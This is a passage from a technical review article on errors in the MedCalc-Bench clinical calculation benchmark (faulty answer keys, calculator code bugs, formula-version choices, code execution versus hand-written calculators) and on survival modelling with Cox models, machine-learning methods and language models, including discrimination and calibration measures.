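Khandekar and colleagues built the key with the help of language models. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and scripts applied the formulas. Medical professionals then verified and corrected the extracted values.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the benchmark's 1,047 answers in three stages. First, five separate runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each answer and its working, and at least four of the five judged 279 answers (26.6%) wrong. Five new runs then recalculated every answer from the note and question alone, using web search and code, and reached sufficient agreement on 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the benchmark's by more than 5%, and in another 66 the runs concluded that the note didn't allow an answer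 to be calculated. In total, 286 answers (27%) were likely wrong or impossible to compute.

Finally, three physicians recalculated 50 of the disputed cases, one physician per case. Their answers matched the new answers in 37 cases and the original key in 10.

The 27% rests mostly on a single language model, and five runs of the same model can make the same mistake. If the original key was right in a fifth of all disputed cases, as it was in the physicians' sample, the share of bad answers would fall to about 22%. However, Ye and colleagues left out the 160 cases on which the runs' answers didn't agree. Those are probably the hardest, and the key may well be wrong in many of them too.

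One of the bad answers came from a patient whose note gave a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL and no albumin level. GPT-4 had recorded the 17.1 as albumin, a physically impossible level. The question asked for the albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure used to investigate excess acid in the blood. The correction adds 2.5 for every g/dL by which albumin falls short of 4, so the script calculated 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. The arithmetic was correct, but the note didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In another case, the key contained a sodium correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

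When the answer key is wrong, models lose marks for correct answers. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models on the 887 cases with web search and code execution. The models got between 62.5% and 69.4% right against the original key, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected one. Gemini produced most of the corrected answers, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get credit for them. But the physicians' clear preference for the new answers suggests that most of the gain is real.

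The errors also affect models trained on the benchmark. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in the same way, but rewarded one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the physicians' 50 cases, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%.

The benchmark's developers have since released revised versions, so it matters which version a score refers to. Ye and colleagues measured 62.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. They estimate that about 70% of the test cases and annotations changed between the two, so corrected answers may not explain the whole difference.

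### Bugs in the calculators, and what supplying the formula changes

Krohn-Grimberghe audited the benchmark's code, comparing all 55 calculators with their published sources, writing tests for each and fixing more than 20 errors. The Charlson index, for example, gives points for a patient's other illnesses, but its code misspelled "liver_disease" as "liver_diease". The misspelled name matched nothing in the patient's data, so the program silently gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. A similar mismatch removed the chronic-illness points from APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care. Another calculator multiplied by a conversion factor when it should have divided, and a third gave 4 points instead of 6 to patients exactly on the boundary of a scoring band.

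Krohn-Grimberghe also asked how much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from remembering formulas, which doctors rarely need to do. On 1,100 cases from MedCalc-Bench Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, the mid-range model GLM-4.6V scored 52% with the standard prompt and 82% when the prompt included the calculator's formula, scoring rules and expected units. Also telling the model which hospital visit to take the values from added only half a percentage point.

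The supplied text gave the model each formula and also specified which version and conventions the answer key used, so the 30-point gain can't all be attributed to memory. GLM-4.6V also had access to Python and may have used it for some of the baseline answers, so 52% may overstate what it could do without code. The related model GLM-4.7 gained more, rising from 36% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases.

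The same paper's figure of 95% to 97% for GPT-5.2 is an estimate, because Krohn-Grimberghe never ran GPT-5.2 on all 1,100 test cases. He gave it only the 198 that GLM-4.6V had got wrong when given the formula and extra instructions, and it solved 140. He assumed that it would also solve the 902 cases that GLM-4.6V had got right, which gives (902 + 140)/1,100 = 94.7%. The higher figure of 97.4% also counts as correct 19 failures that he attributed to faults in the benchmark and 10 that he found ambiguous.

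The assumption is plausible for a stronger model, but nobody checked it. If GPT-5.2 had missed 3% of the 902 cases, the lower figure would be about 92%. The audit of its failures is still useful because it attributes 29 of the remaining 58 to the model and the rest to faults or ambiguities in the test.

### Which version of a formula is correct

Some of the errors on Krohn-Grimberghe's list are disagreements about which version of a score to use. He replaced the benchmark's MELD-Na score, which measures the severity of liver disease, with the newer MELD 3.0. Whether using the older score was an error depends on the purpose of the calculation. According to *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), the US transplant system adopted MELD 3.0 in July 2023 for allocating livers, but MELD-Na remains in use elsewhere. A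 question that asks for "the MELD score" without a date, country or purpose may have several reasonable answers.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared all 55 calculators with the current literature and raised concerns about 16. A single annotator did the review, which they describe as preliminary. Guidelines have replaced four of the 16, including MELD-Na and the Framingham score. For others, the right version depends on where the patient lives. For example, a score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat gives women an extra point under the 2023 US guideline but not under the 2024 European guideline.

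Using a different version of a formula can change the result far more than a rounding error. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent amount of morphine. Ye and colleagues point out that older US guidance used a conversion factor of 12 for methadone doses above 60 mg a day, while the current guidance uses 4.7 and includes a warning that the conversion is unreliable at higher doses. A daily dose of 80 mg is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance. Some US states still publish the older factor.

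Even a single named formula can require a choice of inputs. Cockcroft-Gault uses the patient's weight, but doctors disagree on whether to use actual weight, an ideal weight calculated from height, or something in between. In one test case, Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had the same language model write two programs for the formula, and both did the arithmetic correctly. The program written with the benchmark's instructions used an ideal weight of 52.8 kg and gave 41 mL/min, which is correct according to the answer key. The program written without those instructions used the actual weight of 61 kg and gave 47 mL/min.

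A benchmark can only show whether a model follows the convention used in the answer key. In clinical use, someone has to decide which version of the formula applies and state it, as they would the patient's age. Otherwise, a language model is likely to use whichever version its training made most probable.

### Model arithmetic, generated programs and hand-written calculators

Once the version is settled, the language model can do the arithmetic itself, write a program for the case, or pass the values to a calculator that a person wrote and tested beforehand. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared these three methods in September 2026 on the 1,100 cases of MedCalc-Bench Verified. In the main comparison they gave the model both the formula and the correct input values, so it didn't have to remember the formula or find the values. The library of hand-written calculators covered 22 of the 55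 formulas and gave no answer for the rest.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-32B as the language model | Correct on the 440 cases the library covers | Correct on all 1,100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model does the arithmetic | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Model writes a program | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| Hand-written library | 100% | 40.0% (no answer on 660) |

Writing a program improved overall accuracy by 7 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 14.6. The interval is wide because the cases come from only 55 calculators, and cases that use the same calculator tend to succeed or fail together. Much of the gain came from the four calculators that guidelines have replaced. Without them, the gain is 3.4 points and the interval includes zero.

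Results for smaller models were mixed. With programs, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 72.0% to 75.3%, which could be chance. Mistral-7B fell from 39.1% to 31.4%, and nearly a third of its attempts with programs produced no valid answer. Generated code helps only if the model can write code that works. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't tell from this comparison how large the gain would be for a current frontier model.

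One annotator read 60 of the 32B model's wrong answers from programs that had run successfully. The computer had executed every program as written, but 32 of the programs used a wrong value or unit, often because they converted a number that was already in the right unit. Another 24 took the wrong branch, typically by putting a value into the neighbouring band of a scoring table, and only 4 translated the formula incorrectly.

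When the researchers withheld both the formula and the input values, the 32B model's accuracy with programs fell from 90.5% to 44.7%. Since they removed the two together, the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. But when the model extracted the values for the hand-written library, 97.5% of answers to the 440 covered cases were right. Extraction was therefore reliable on those cases, at least once the prompt listed the values to look for. The library covers only laboratory, physical and date calculations. Point scores may be harder because they can require a judgement, such as whether a patient has heart failure, and not just a number from the note.

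An earlier study by Goodell and colleagues (2025) also supports using prepared calculators. According to Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, it found that ChatGPT without tools got about a third of its trials wrong across 48 calculation tasks, and that tools built for specific calculations were more accurate than letting the model write and run its own code.

One compromise is to use the library where it has the right calculator and a generated program elsewhere. With the 32B model, this combination got 91.1% right when given the correct values, barely more than generated programs alone, because those programs were already nearly perfect on the cases the library covers. A stronger reason to use the library is that people can test it before any patient depends on it. Refusing to answer the 660 cases it doesn't cover is inconvenient but safer than giving a confident wrong answer.

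Someone still has to write the library's formulas down correctly, which is harder than it sounds. When Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the 55 formula descriptions they had given the models, 28 were wrong or incomplete, and 10 of those couldn't reproduce the benchmark's answer. They corrected the descriptions and reran the tests.

### Choosing a calculator and working from hospital tables

MedCalc-Bench provides the name of the calculator and a note containing the relevant facts, both of which a doctor's question often lacks. For example, a doctor might ask how to weigh a patient's risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding before prescribing a blood thinner. Answering this requires two calculators, neither of which the doctor has named.

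*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,268 cases covering 77 calculators. Some cases require several calculators, and in 62 of these, one calculator uses another's result as an input. MedRaC, an existing system that finds formulas by searching for text similar to the question, handled questions that named the calculator. It retrieved no valid calculators for the 62 cases, where the questions described a clinical goal instead.

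*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also required models to find the data by querying a database of patient records. Across 118 tasks and 23 models, even the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had trouble choosing all the calculators a task needed and retrieving the right data. The models also tended not to use external tools for arithmetic, although Python was available. Developers may therefore have to require systems to run code for calculations.

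*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents (language models that can write and run programs over many steps) can calculate clinical measures for entire hospital databases. Its 28 tasks use real records from intensive care or the wider hospital, and include MELD, the Charlson index and several intensive-care severity scores. The databases have no column for the finished score, so an agent has to work out which codes stand for a drug or measurement, which hours count, and what to do when a value is missing.

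Two OpenAI models, GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5, attempted each task five times with only the task description and the database, and five times with a written procedure as well. Each procedure set out the rules, codes and time windows, and two clinicians had reviewed it. The procedures raised the average share of matching values from 70% to 84%, but only 25 of the 280 runs with a procedure passed every check, compared with 13 of 280 without one. Claude models did slightly better, passing every check in 37 of 280 runs with a procedure.

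The checks are strict, so a run could fail even if it was right for most patients. Depending on the task, between 85% and 100% of the values in every scored column have to match, and the output tables range from about 41,000 rows to more than four million. Even in failed runs, the agents usually identified the right patients and time periods. Of the 522 OpenAI runs that failed with or without a procedure, 468 met the requirement for covering the right rows and fell short only on the values.

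The task on suspected infection shows how this happens. The definition pairs each antibiotic with a laboratory culture taken up to 72 hours before it or 24 hours after. A culture taken before the antibiotic takes precedence over one taken after, and if several qualify, the earliest counts. An agent that knows the time limits but not the tie-breaking rules will produce a plausible table with the wrong culture in some rows. None of the 20 OpenAI runs on the easier version passed, though the written procedure raised the average match from 72% to 82%.

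Existing code helped more than written instructions. On a subset of ten tasks, agents given the database code that defined the reference answers passed every check in 49 of 100 runs, compared with 7 of 100 for agents given the written procedure. This is unsurprising, because the agents could largely reuse the code on some tasks. On others, they had to adapt it to work without tables that the researchers had removed. The result suggests that a hospital with a tested calculation should give the agent the code rather than a written description.

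The reference answers may still be clinically wrong. Ill and colleagues measured agreement with widely used public research code, and their own reviewers found problems in that code. The code for SOFA, a score of organ failure, gives zero points to an organ with no measurements, as if it were healthy. An agent that instead reported the measurement as missing would lose marks.

### What running code fixes and what it leaves open

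Running code almost eliminates arithmetic errors, but it doesn't prevent the use of a wrong version, value, unit or scoring band. A bug in the code also affects every similar patient in the same way. The misspelled name in the Charlson code lowered the score of every patient with liver disease, so averaging over thousands of patients wouldn't have removed the error, but correcting that one word fixes every later score.

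Testing a scoring table for bugs requires at least one patient with each condition and one on each side of every boundary, with totals worked out independently. One test patient with liver disease would have exposed the misspelling.

The Cox program needs at least two test patients. The baseline patient, aged 60 with no spread to the nodes, should get exactly 80%. A program that uses the full age instead of the years above 60 would give 26%, so this test would catch that error. It wouldn't catch a reversed sign, because the baseline patient's linear predictor is zero with either sign. Testing the 70-year-old, who should get 64%, would reveal a reversed sign.

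Other checks can examine the inputs before the program runs. The system built by Zhao and colleagues checks that every required value is present, has the right type and unit, and matches one of the calculator's options if it has a fixed list. It then compares the values with the patient's notes and returns to the extraction step if anything is wrong. A simple limit on plausible values would also have rejected an albumin of 17.1.

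The July creatinine of 1.0 would pass all the checks on type, unit and range. It was a real measurement from the right patient, but from the wrong date. To catch an error like that, the system has to show which value it used and where in the record it found it, so that someone who knows what the question is for can check.

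## Learning survival curves from patient outcomes

An analyst who estimates the weights of a Cox model, or trains a neural network to replace them, often knows only that a patient was alive at the last visit. This is true of 1,712 of the 2,708 patients in one of the lung cancer studies below.

### Fitting a model to lower bounds

Statisticians usually fit a model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. They call the probability of those outcomes, as a function of the parameters, the likelihood. Deaths and censored patients contribute to the likelihood differently.

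A patient who died at time t contributes f(t), the predicted density at t. This is roughly the chance of dying in a short interval around t, divided by the interval's length, and it equals the hazard at t times the probability of surviving to t. A patient last seen alive at time c contributes S(c), the predicted probability of surviving past c. The likelihood multiplies these together:

L = (product of f(t) over the deaths) × (product of S(c) over the censored patients)

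For example, two of the clinic's five patients died, at years 1 and 3, and follow-up of the other three ended at years 2, 4 and 5. Suppose the model's only adjustable number is a constant hazard λ. Then S(t) = exp(−λt) and f(t) = λ exp(−λt), so the likelihood is λ² exp(−15λ), where 15 is the total years of observation for all five patients. The likelihood is highest at λ = 2/15, the number of deaths divided by the years of observation.

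| Treatment of the three censored patients | Hazard per year | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at last contact | 2/15 = 0.13 | 67% |
| Counted as deaths at last contact | 5/15 = 0.33 | 37% |
| Left out | 2/4 = 0.50 | 22% |

Leaving out the censored patients causes the largest error, because it discards 11 years of follow-up in which nobody died. Including them correctly still gives 67%, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate from the same records was 53%. The difference comes from assuming a constant hazard, and five patients are too few to test that assumption. Like the Kaplan-Meier estimate, the likelihood also assumes that people who leave follow-up face the same later risk as those who stay.

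### From weighted sums to neural networks

Cox regression avoids assuming any shape for the baseline hazard. At each death, the analyst calculates the probability that this patient, out of everyone still under observation, would be the one to die:

exp(linear predictor of the patient who died) / (sum of exp(linear predictor) over everyone under observation)

If the clinic's first death was in a patient with twice the baseline hazard and the other four patients had the baseline hazard, the probability that this patient was the one to die is 2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. With equal hazards it would be 1/5, so the death is evidence for the higher hazard. The patient lost at year 2 is included in the denominator for the first death but not for the second. The partial likelihood is the product of these fractions, one for each death. The baseline hazard cancels out of every fraction, so the analyst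 has to estimate it separately.

A basic Cox model gives each variable a linear effect that doesn't depend on the other variables. In the invented model, each year of age adds 0.03 to the linear predictor, whether the patient is 45 or 85 and whether or not the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. An analyst can add terms for curved effects and interactions between variables, but has to specify them in advance. The more flexible designs search the data for such patterns.

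A random survival forest does this by dividing patients into groups. To grow one tree, the program takes a random sample of patients and finds the yes-or-no question, such as "older than 70?", that splits them into the two groups with the most different survival. It then splits each group again the same way, stopping when the groups are small. Each final group gets its own survival estimate, much as in a Kaplan-Meier curve. Changing a few patients in the sample can change a single tree a great deal, so the forest averages hundreds of trees. Each tree is grown from a different random sample, and each split can use only a random selection of the features.

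DeepSurv stays much closer to Cox. It replaces the linear predictor with the output of a neural network, which *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (2025) writes as

h(t | X) = h₀(t) exp(f(X))

where X stands for the patient's values, h₀ for the baseline hazard and f for the network. Training uses the Cox partial likelihood. The network can learn that age matters more once the cancer has spread, but any two patients' hazards still keep the same ratio at all times.

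That restriction, known as proportional hazards, can be wrong. For example, one patient might face a dangerous operation and another a slowly worsening disease. The first has a 20% chance of dying in year 1, then 10% in year 2 and 5% in year 3 if still alive. The second has the same risks in reverse order. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives both patients a 68% chance (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95) of surviving three years, but the first has an 80% chance of surviving the first year and the second has a 95% chance. A Cox model or DeepSurv network can't produce both curves from one baseline, because it makes one patient's hazard a fixed multiple of the other's, and survival curves related in that way can't separate and then meet again.

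Discrete-time networks divide follow-up into intervals and predict a separate hazard for each one, which is the risk of dying in that interval for a patient alive at its start. This makes the likelihood simple. A patient who died in year 3 contributes the predicted chance of surviving year 1, times that of surviving year 2, times that of dying in year 3. A patient last seen at the end of year 2 contributes only the first two. DeepHit, the best-known network of this family, predicts the probability that death falls in each interval, and the hazards can be calculated from these probabilities. Its training also penalizes ranking patients in the wrong order. Predicting a separate risk for each interval gives a network many more quantities to learn from the same number of deaths.

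### Models trained on simulated patients

All these models have to be trained from scratch on each new dataset. In *SurvPFN*, Böhm, Purucker and colleagues (2026) tried to do most of the learning in advance. They generated millions of artificial survival datasets, each with its own invented relationship between patient features and risk. They drew the times of death from Weibull distributions, a standard family in which the hazard can rise or fall over time, and cut follow-up short for some patients. They made about half of the datasets violate the proportional hazards assumption.

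A small transformer trained on these datasets takes as input a table of patients and their outcomes, plus one new patient, and predicts when the new patient will die. It has learned a general method for turning a table of outcomes into a survival curve, so it can process a real dataset in a single pass without changing its weights.

Böhm and colleagues also trained a version in which the column that distinguishes deaths from censored follow-up had the same value for every patient. This version ranked patients almost as well, but its probabilities were noticeably worse. Long follow-up tends to go with low risk whether it ends in death or censoring, so the observed times alone preserve much of the ranking. Estimating the height of the survival curve correctly also requires information about which times are only lower bounds on survival.

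*SurvICL* (Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the simulation, which provides a time of death for every artificial patient, including those whose follow-up it cuts short. The model receives a censored table, as it would in a real clinic, but training compares its predictions with the true times of death. Training therefore needs no censored likelihood, and the model has to learn how to correct for censoring. The correction can only be as good as the simulation, though, since real patients may leave follow-up for reasons that the simulator doesn't include.

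### How often learned models beat Cox

Most comparisons use two measures. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. A pair is comparable if one patient died while the other was known to be alive. In the clinic's data, 6 of the 10 pairs are comparable. The patient last seen at year 2 and the one who died at year 3 aren't comparable, because nobody knows which lived longer. The integrated Brier score measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. It averages the squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the outcome (1 for alive, 0 for dead) over the follow-up period, so lower is better.

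Burk and colleagues found that no method significantly outperformed the Cox model, whether they tuned the models for the C-index or for the integrated Brier score. All 19 models had the same inputs, and each of the 34 datasets had at least 100 events and more patients than features. On the Brier score, only a variant of the random survival forest and a method that builds up a Cox model in small steps had better average ranks than Cox, and chance could explain the differences. Many machine-learning methods ranked patients about as well as Cox but did worse on the Brier score.

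Burk and colleagues left out DeepSurv and DeepHit, which need a lot of tuning and didn't run reliably in their software. Their result is therefore good evidence about forests and boosting on ordinary clinical tables, but it provides no evidence about deep networks.

*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten methods, five of them deep networks including DeepSurv and DeepHit, on 49 datasets with between 26 and 100,000 observations. The deep networks improved more than other methods as datasets grew, but did notably worse when there were many features, especially when there were more features than patients. Dening and colleagues conclude that the Cox model is competitive only under conditions that earlier benchmarks had often taken for granted.

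They also found that part of the apparent weakness of flexible models comes from how researchers tune them. Researchers choose a network's settings, such as its size and how long it trains, by trying several values, and most keep the values with the best C-index. When Dening and colleagues chose by integrated Brier score instead, the probabilities from forests and deep networks improved substantially and the ranking hardly changed. This makes sense because the C-index does not penalise overconfidence. Within any one dataset, the C-index typically differed little between methods.

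In 2026, Böhm and colleagues compared SurvPFN with a Cox model, a random survival forest, DeepSurv and another pretrained model on 22 small datasets, each with at most 1,000 patients and 10 features. The Cox model did best on average, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant. With so few datasets, the test could have missed real differences between the models.

SurvICL did better in October. Alberge and colleagues used 40 datasets while designing it and kept 63 others for the final test. When each model was compared with every other on each dataset, SurvICL had the lower integrated Brier score in 82.9% of its comparisons, and Cox, in second place, had the lower score in 71.3%. SurvICL was the first model to rank above Cox on small datasets, after deep networks, boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and earlier pretrained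 models had failed to do so. Boosted trees kept a slight lead on the largest datasets.

This is the best result so far for a learned model on ordinary tables when every method gets the same data. However, the win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, so a doctor can't use it to judge how much closer to the truth a patient's percentage would be. SurvICL's developers also ran the test themselves. The Cox model, published more than fifty years ago, still finished ahead of 19 of the 20 competing models.

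Results for machine learning are more favourable in the cancer literature. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues, 2025) covered 196 studies published up to early 2023. Only 39 reported comparable C-indices for overall survival. In these, machine learning did better than Cox models for every type of cancer except cervical.

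There are good reasons to discount this. The best performer was usually a new method introduced in the same study, which O'Donnell and colleagues regard as a possible sign of biased study design and selective publication. Only 20% of the 196 studies tested a model on patients from elsewhere, and 11 reported results only for the patients used in training. Nine chose their features using the outcomes of all patients, including those reserved for testing, which inflates the score.

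The sizes of the gains also look suspicious. In the review's table, the C-index in a study of 181 patients with brain tumours is 0.630 for Cox and 0.908 for machine learning. In a study of 181,249 men with prostate cancer, it is 0.801 for Cox and at most 0.806 for any other model. The diseases differ, and the table doesn't show whether both models in each comparison had the same inputs. But chance and selective publication would produce this pattern of larger gains in smaller studies.

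### Where flexible models have more to gain

In *Beyond Cox Models*, Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025) built artificial data to find out when the Cox model's assumptions matter. In one dataset, a different feature controlled the risk of death in each of 16 time intervals, which severely violates proportional hazards. The Cox model reached a C-index of 0.66, while SurvTRACE, a transformer that doesn't assume proportional hazards, reached 0.90. All models had the same inputs, so the gap is due to the models' design.

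In another dataset, hazards were proportional but depended on the features in a complicated way, for instance through the product of two of them. With 300 training patients, Cox did best even though its assumptions were wrong, because the sample was too small for the other models to separate the real pattern from noise. Boosted trees overtook it at 600 patients, SurvTRACE at 1,200, and random survival forests and DeepHit at 2,400. More than 70% of the datasets that Alberge and colleagues collected have fewer than 1,000 samples, so many clinical studies are too small for some of these models to show an advantage even where one exists.

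Real data are seldom as extreme as artificial data. Rossi and colleagues also tested the models on three clinical datasets, each with between 1,903 and 6,524 patients. On two of them, most models did about equally well. The models that don't assume proportional hazards had a visible advantage only on the third, a breast cancer dataset called METABRIC, and only under a version of the C-index that allows the ranking of two patients to change over time.

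A Cox model needs numerical inputs, so it can't use images or free text directly. Someone has to measure a tumour on a scan, for example, before its size can enter the formula. A neural network can take the scan itself and may pick up features that nobody thought to measure. If the network outperforms a Cox model that didn't have the scan, the gain may come from the extra information rather than from how the network models survival. Even when the network ranks patients by risk more accurately, its probabilities may still be poorly calibrated.

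### Language models that read the notes

A study at University Hospital Essen shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 4 Scout the notes written before treatment for 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. Without training on the task, the model listed each patient's other illnesses and the places the cancer had spread to. It also recorded seven yes-or-no items, such as pain or impaired mobility, and scored physical condition and likelihood of survival, each from 0 to 100.

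A random survival forest, not the language model, produced the survival curves. The forest learned from the patients' outcomes and a table with the language model's answers as columns.

| Inputs | C-index, lung cancer | C-index, colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage alone | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Stage, age and sex (and tumour type for lung cancer) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the notes converted to numbers by a text-embedding model | 0.69 | 0.68 |
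| The same, plus the features extracted by Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The headline comparison is with stage alone, 0.72 against 0.64 for lung cancer and 0.70 against 0.59 for colon cancer. The second row is a fairer baseline because it includes age, which hospitals can get without a language model. Against that baseline, the gain is still 0.08 for lung cancer but falls from 0.11 to 0.04 for colon cancer. For colon cancer, the advantage of the extracted features over the simpler numerical encoding was also small enough to be due to chance.

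The inputs differ between rows to test whether the notes contain useful information beyond the structured record. The notes clearly do, at least for lung cancer. Some of the credit belongs to the doctors who examined the patients and wrote down what they saw. The language model adds speed, since nobody would read thousands of files to fill in such a table by hand.

The model also extracted information from the notes fairly accurately. Kiermeyer and colleagues checked a sample of illnesses that the model had reported but that were missing from the hospital's coded records, and the notes supported 266 of 269 in the lung cancer group and 242 of 251 in the colon cancer group. The yes-or-no items were less reliable. Puzzlingly, lung cancer patients with one of these labels, "high-risk status", had a 29% lower hazard than those without it, after a Cox model adjusted for the other items. The label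 may reflect how doctors write up certain patients, so a feature's name isn't a safe guide to what it measures. All the patients came from one hospital, and the notes at another could be quite different.

### Language models fine-tuned for survival

A language model can also learn from the outcomes directly. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) requires a correct answer for every example, but a censored patient has no known time of death. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, avoided this problem by training the model on comparable pairs of patients. Each example describes both patients in words, and the model predicts which will die first. A censored patient can be included in a pair if the other patient died before the censored patient's follow-up ended.

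The model scores a new patient by comparing them with 50 patients from the training data. The score is the share of those comparisons in which the model rates the new patient as higher risk. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts that the patient will die before 30 of the 50. It does not mean a 60% chance of death, and converting it into a survival probability would require another step, such as estimating a baseline as in a Cox model.

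In predicting death from intensive-care records, a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights had a C-index of 0.776, compared with 0.753 for Cox and 0.766 for DeepSurv. In predicting bone fractures, the Llama model scored 0.742 and Cox 0.737, which is nearly equal. The comparison is fair because all the models used the same structured inputs. The 95% intervals for the language model and Cox overlap in both tasks. The language model needs 50 comparisons per patient, while Cox needs one weighted sum.

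In *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) fitted a Cox model, used it to calculate each patient's risk, and trained a small Qwen model to write that number, such as "0.2374", after reading a description of the patient. On data from 500 heart attack patients, the language model had a C-index of 0.756, compared with 0.766 for the Cox model with the same inputs. The language model's probabilities were also slightly less well calibrated.

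Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can't perform better than the Cox model. It was trained only on the output of a formula that ordinary code computes exactly, not on patients' outcomes. The researchers hope that a model that reads text will work better when hospitals record different variables, but they haven't tested that yet.

### Very large collections of records

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M by modifying GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Instead of a piece of text, each token stands for a diagnosis, a lifestyle factor or death, together with the person's age at the time. They trained the model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and tested it without adjustment on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. It has 2.2 million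 weights, which is very small for a language model.

Delphi-2M predicts both which token comes next and when, so it outputs a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. Suppose that, converted to yearly figures, the rates are 0.02 for death and 0.48 for everything else combined. The total is 0.50 per year, so the average wait for the next event is two years, and the chance that this event is death is 0.02/0.50, or 4%. A person's future can be simulated by drawing an event and a waiting time at random, adding them to the history and repeating the process. The share of many such futures in which the person is alive at 70 estimates their probability of surviving to that age.

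For death, the model had an AUC of 0.97 in the British validation data. This means that if we pick one person who was about to die and another of the same sex and similar age who wasn't, the model gives the first a higher death rate 97% of the time. This task is easier than the figure suggests, because the model is predicting the next event in the record, and a serious diagnosis often comes just before a death. Averaged over all diseases, the AUC was 0.76 for the next event and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

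Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with risk scores that doctors already use. Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the scores did, and death better. The scores use different inputs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Delphi-2M's performance comes from the transformer and how much from a long medical history. For diabetes, a simpler method did better because it had a more informative input. A single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, predicted the disease better than Delphi-2M did from a person's recorded diagnoses and lifestyle.

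## Ranking patients correctly and giving correct probabilities

Delphi-2M's AUC of 0.97 for death measures how well the model ranks people by risk. Doubling every death rate it predicts would leave the AUC at 0.97, because the ranking wouldn't change. But if the original rates were right, the survival probabilities calculated from the doubled ones would be too low.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk, and calibration is the agreement between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes. A model can be good at one and bad at the other.

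### A correct ranking with every probability wrong

Suppose three groups of 100 patients have true five-year survival rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. The model ranks the groups correctly, but every probability is 50 percentage points too low. Patients in the group with the highest survival rate would hear that they will probably die within five years, although 80% of them will survive.

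A wrong baseline can cause this kind of error. In a Cox model, a baseline hazard 4.5 times too high would turn survival probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% into about 10%, 20% and 37%. All patients share the baseline, so the mistake does not change their ranking.

The table compares this model with three others, assuming that exactly 60, 70 and 80 patients survive. To measure ranking, we pair each patient who died within five years with each survivor and count the pair as correct if the model gave the survivor the higher chance of survival. A tie counts as half a correct pair.

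| Predicted survival in the three groups | Pairs ranked correctly | Brier score at five years |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80% (the truth) | 61% | 0.203 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 61% | 0.453 |
| 50%, 70%, 90% | 61% | 0.210 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 50% | 0.210 |

Even the true probabilities rank only 61% of pairs correctly, because some patients in the best group die and most in the worst group live. The model whose probabilities are 50 points too low also ranks 61% correctly.

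The Brier score, here calculated at five years only, does penalize that model heavily, but it gives the same 0.210 to two models with opposite faults. One predicts 50%, 70% and 90% for the three groups, which ranks them correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. The other predicts 70% for everyone, which is calibrated because 210 of the 300 patients survive, but doesn't rank patients at all. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to these measures, therefore describes separate checks of discrimination and calibration as more informative than a combined score.

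### What each measure tests

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| C-index | Did patients with a higher predicted risk die sooner? |
| Calibration at one time point | By a chosen time, had as many patients died as the model predicted? |
| D-calibration | Over the whole of follow-up, did patients die at the points on their own curves that the model predicted? |
| Integrated Brier score | How far were the predicted probabilities from the outcomes, averaged over follow-up? |

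To check calibration at one time point, also called 1-calibration, an analyst sorts patients by their predicted survival at that time and divides them into groups, usually ten. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test then compares the number of deaths in each group, O, with the number the model predicted, E. If p is the average predicted risk of death in the group, the group contributes

(O − E)² / (E × (1 − p))

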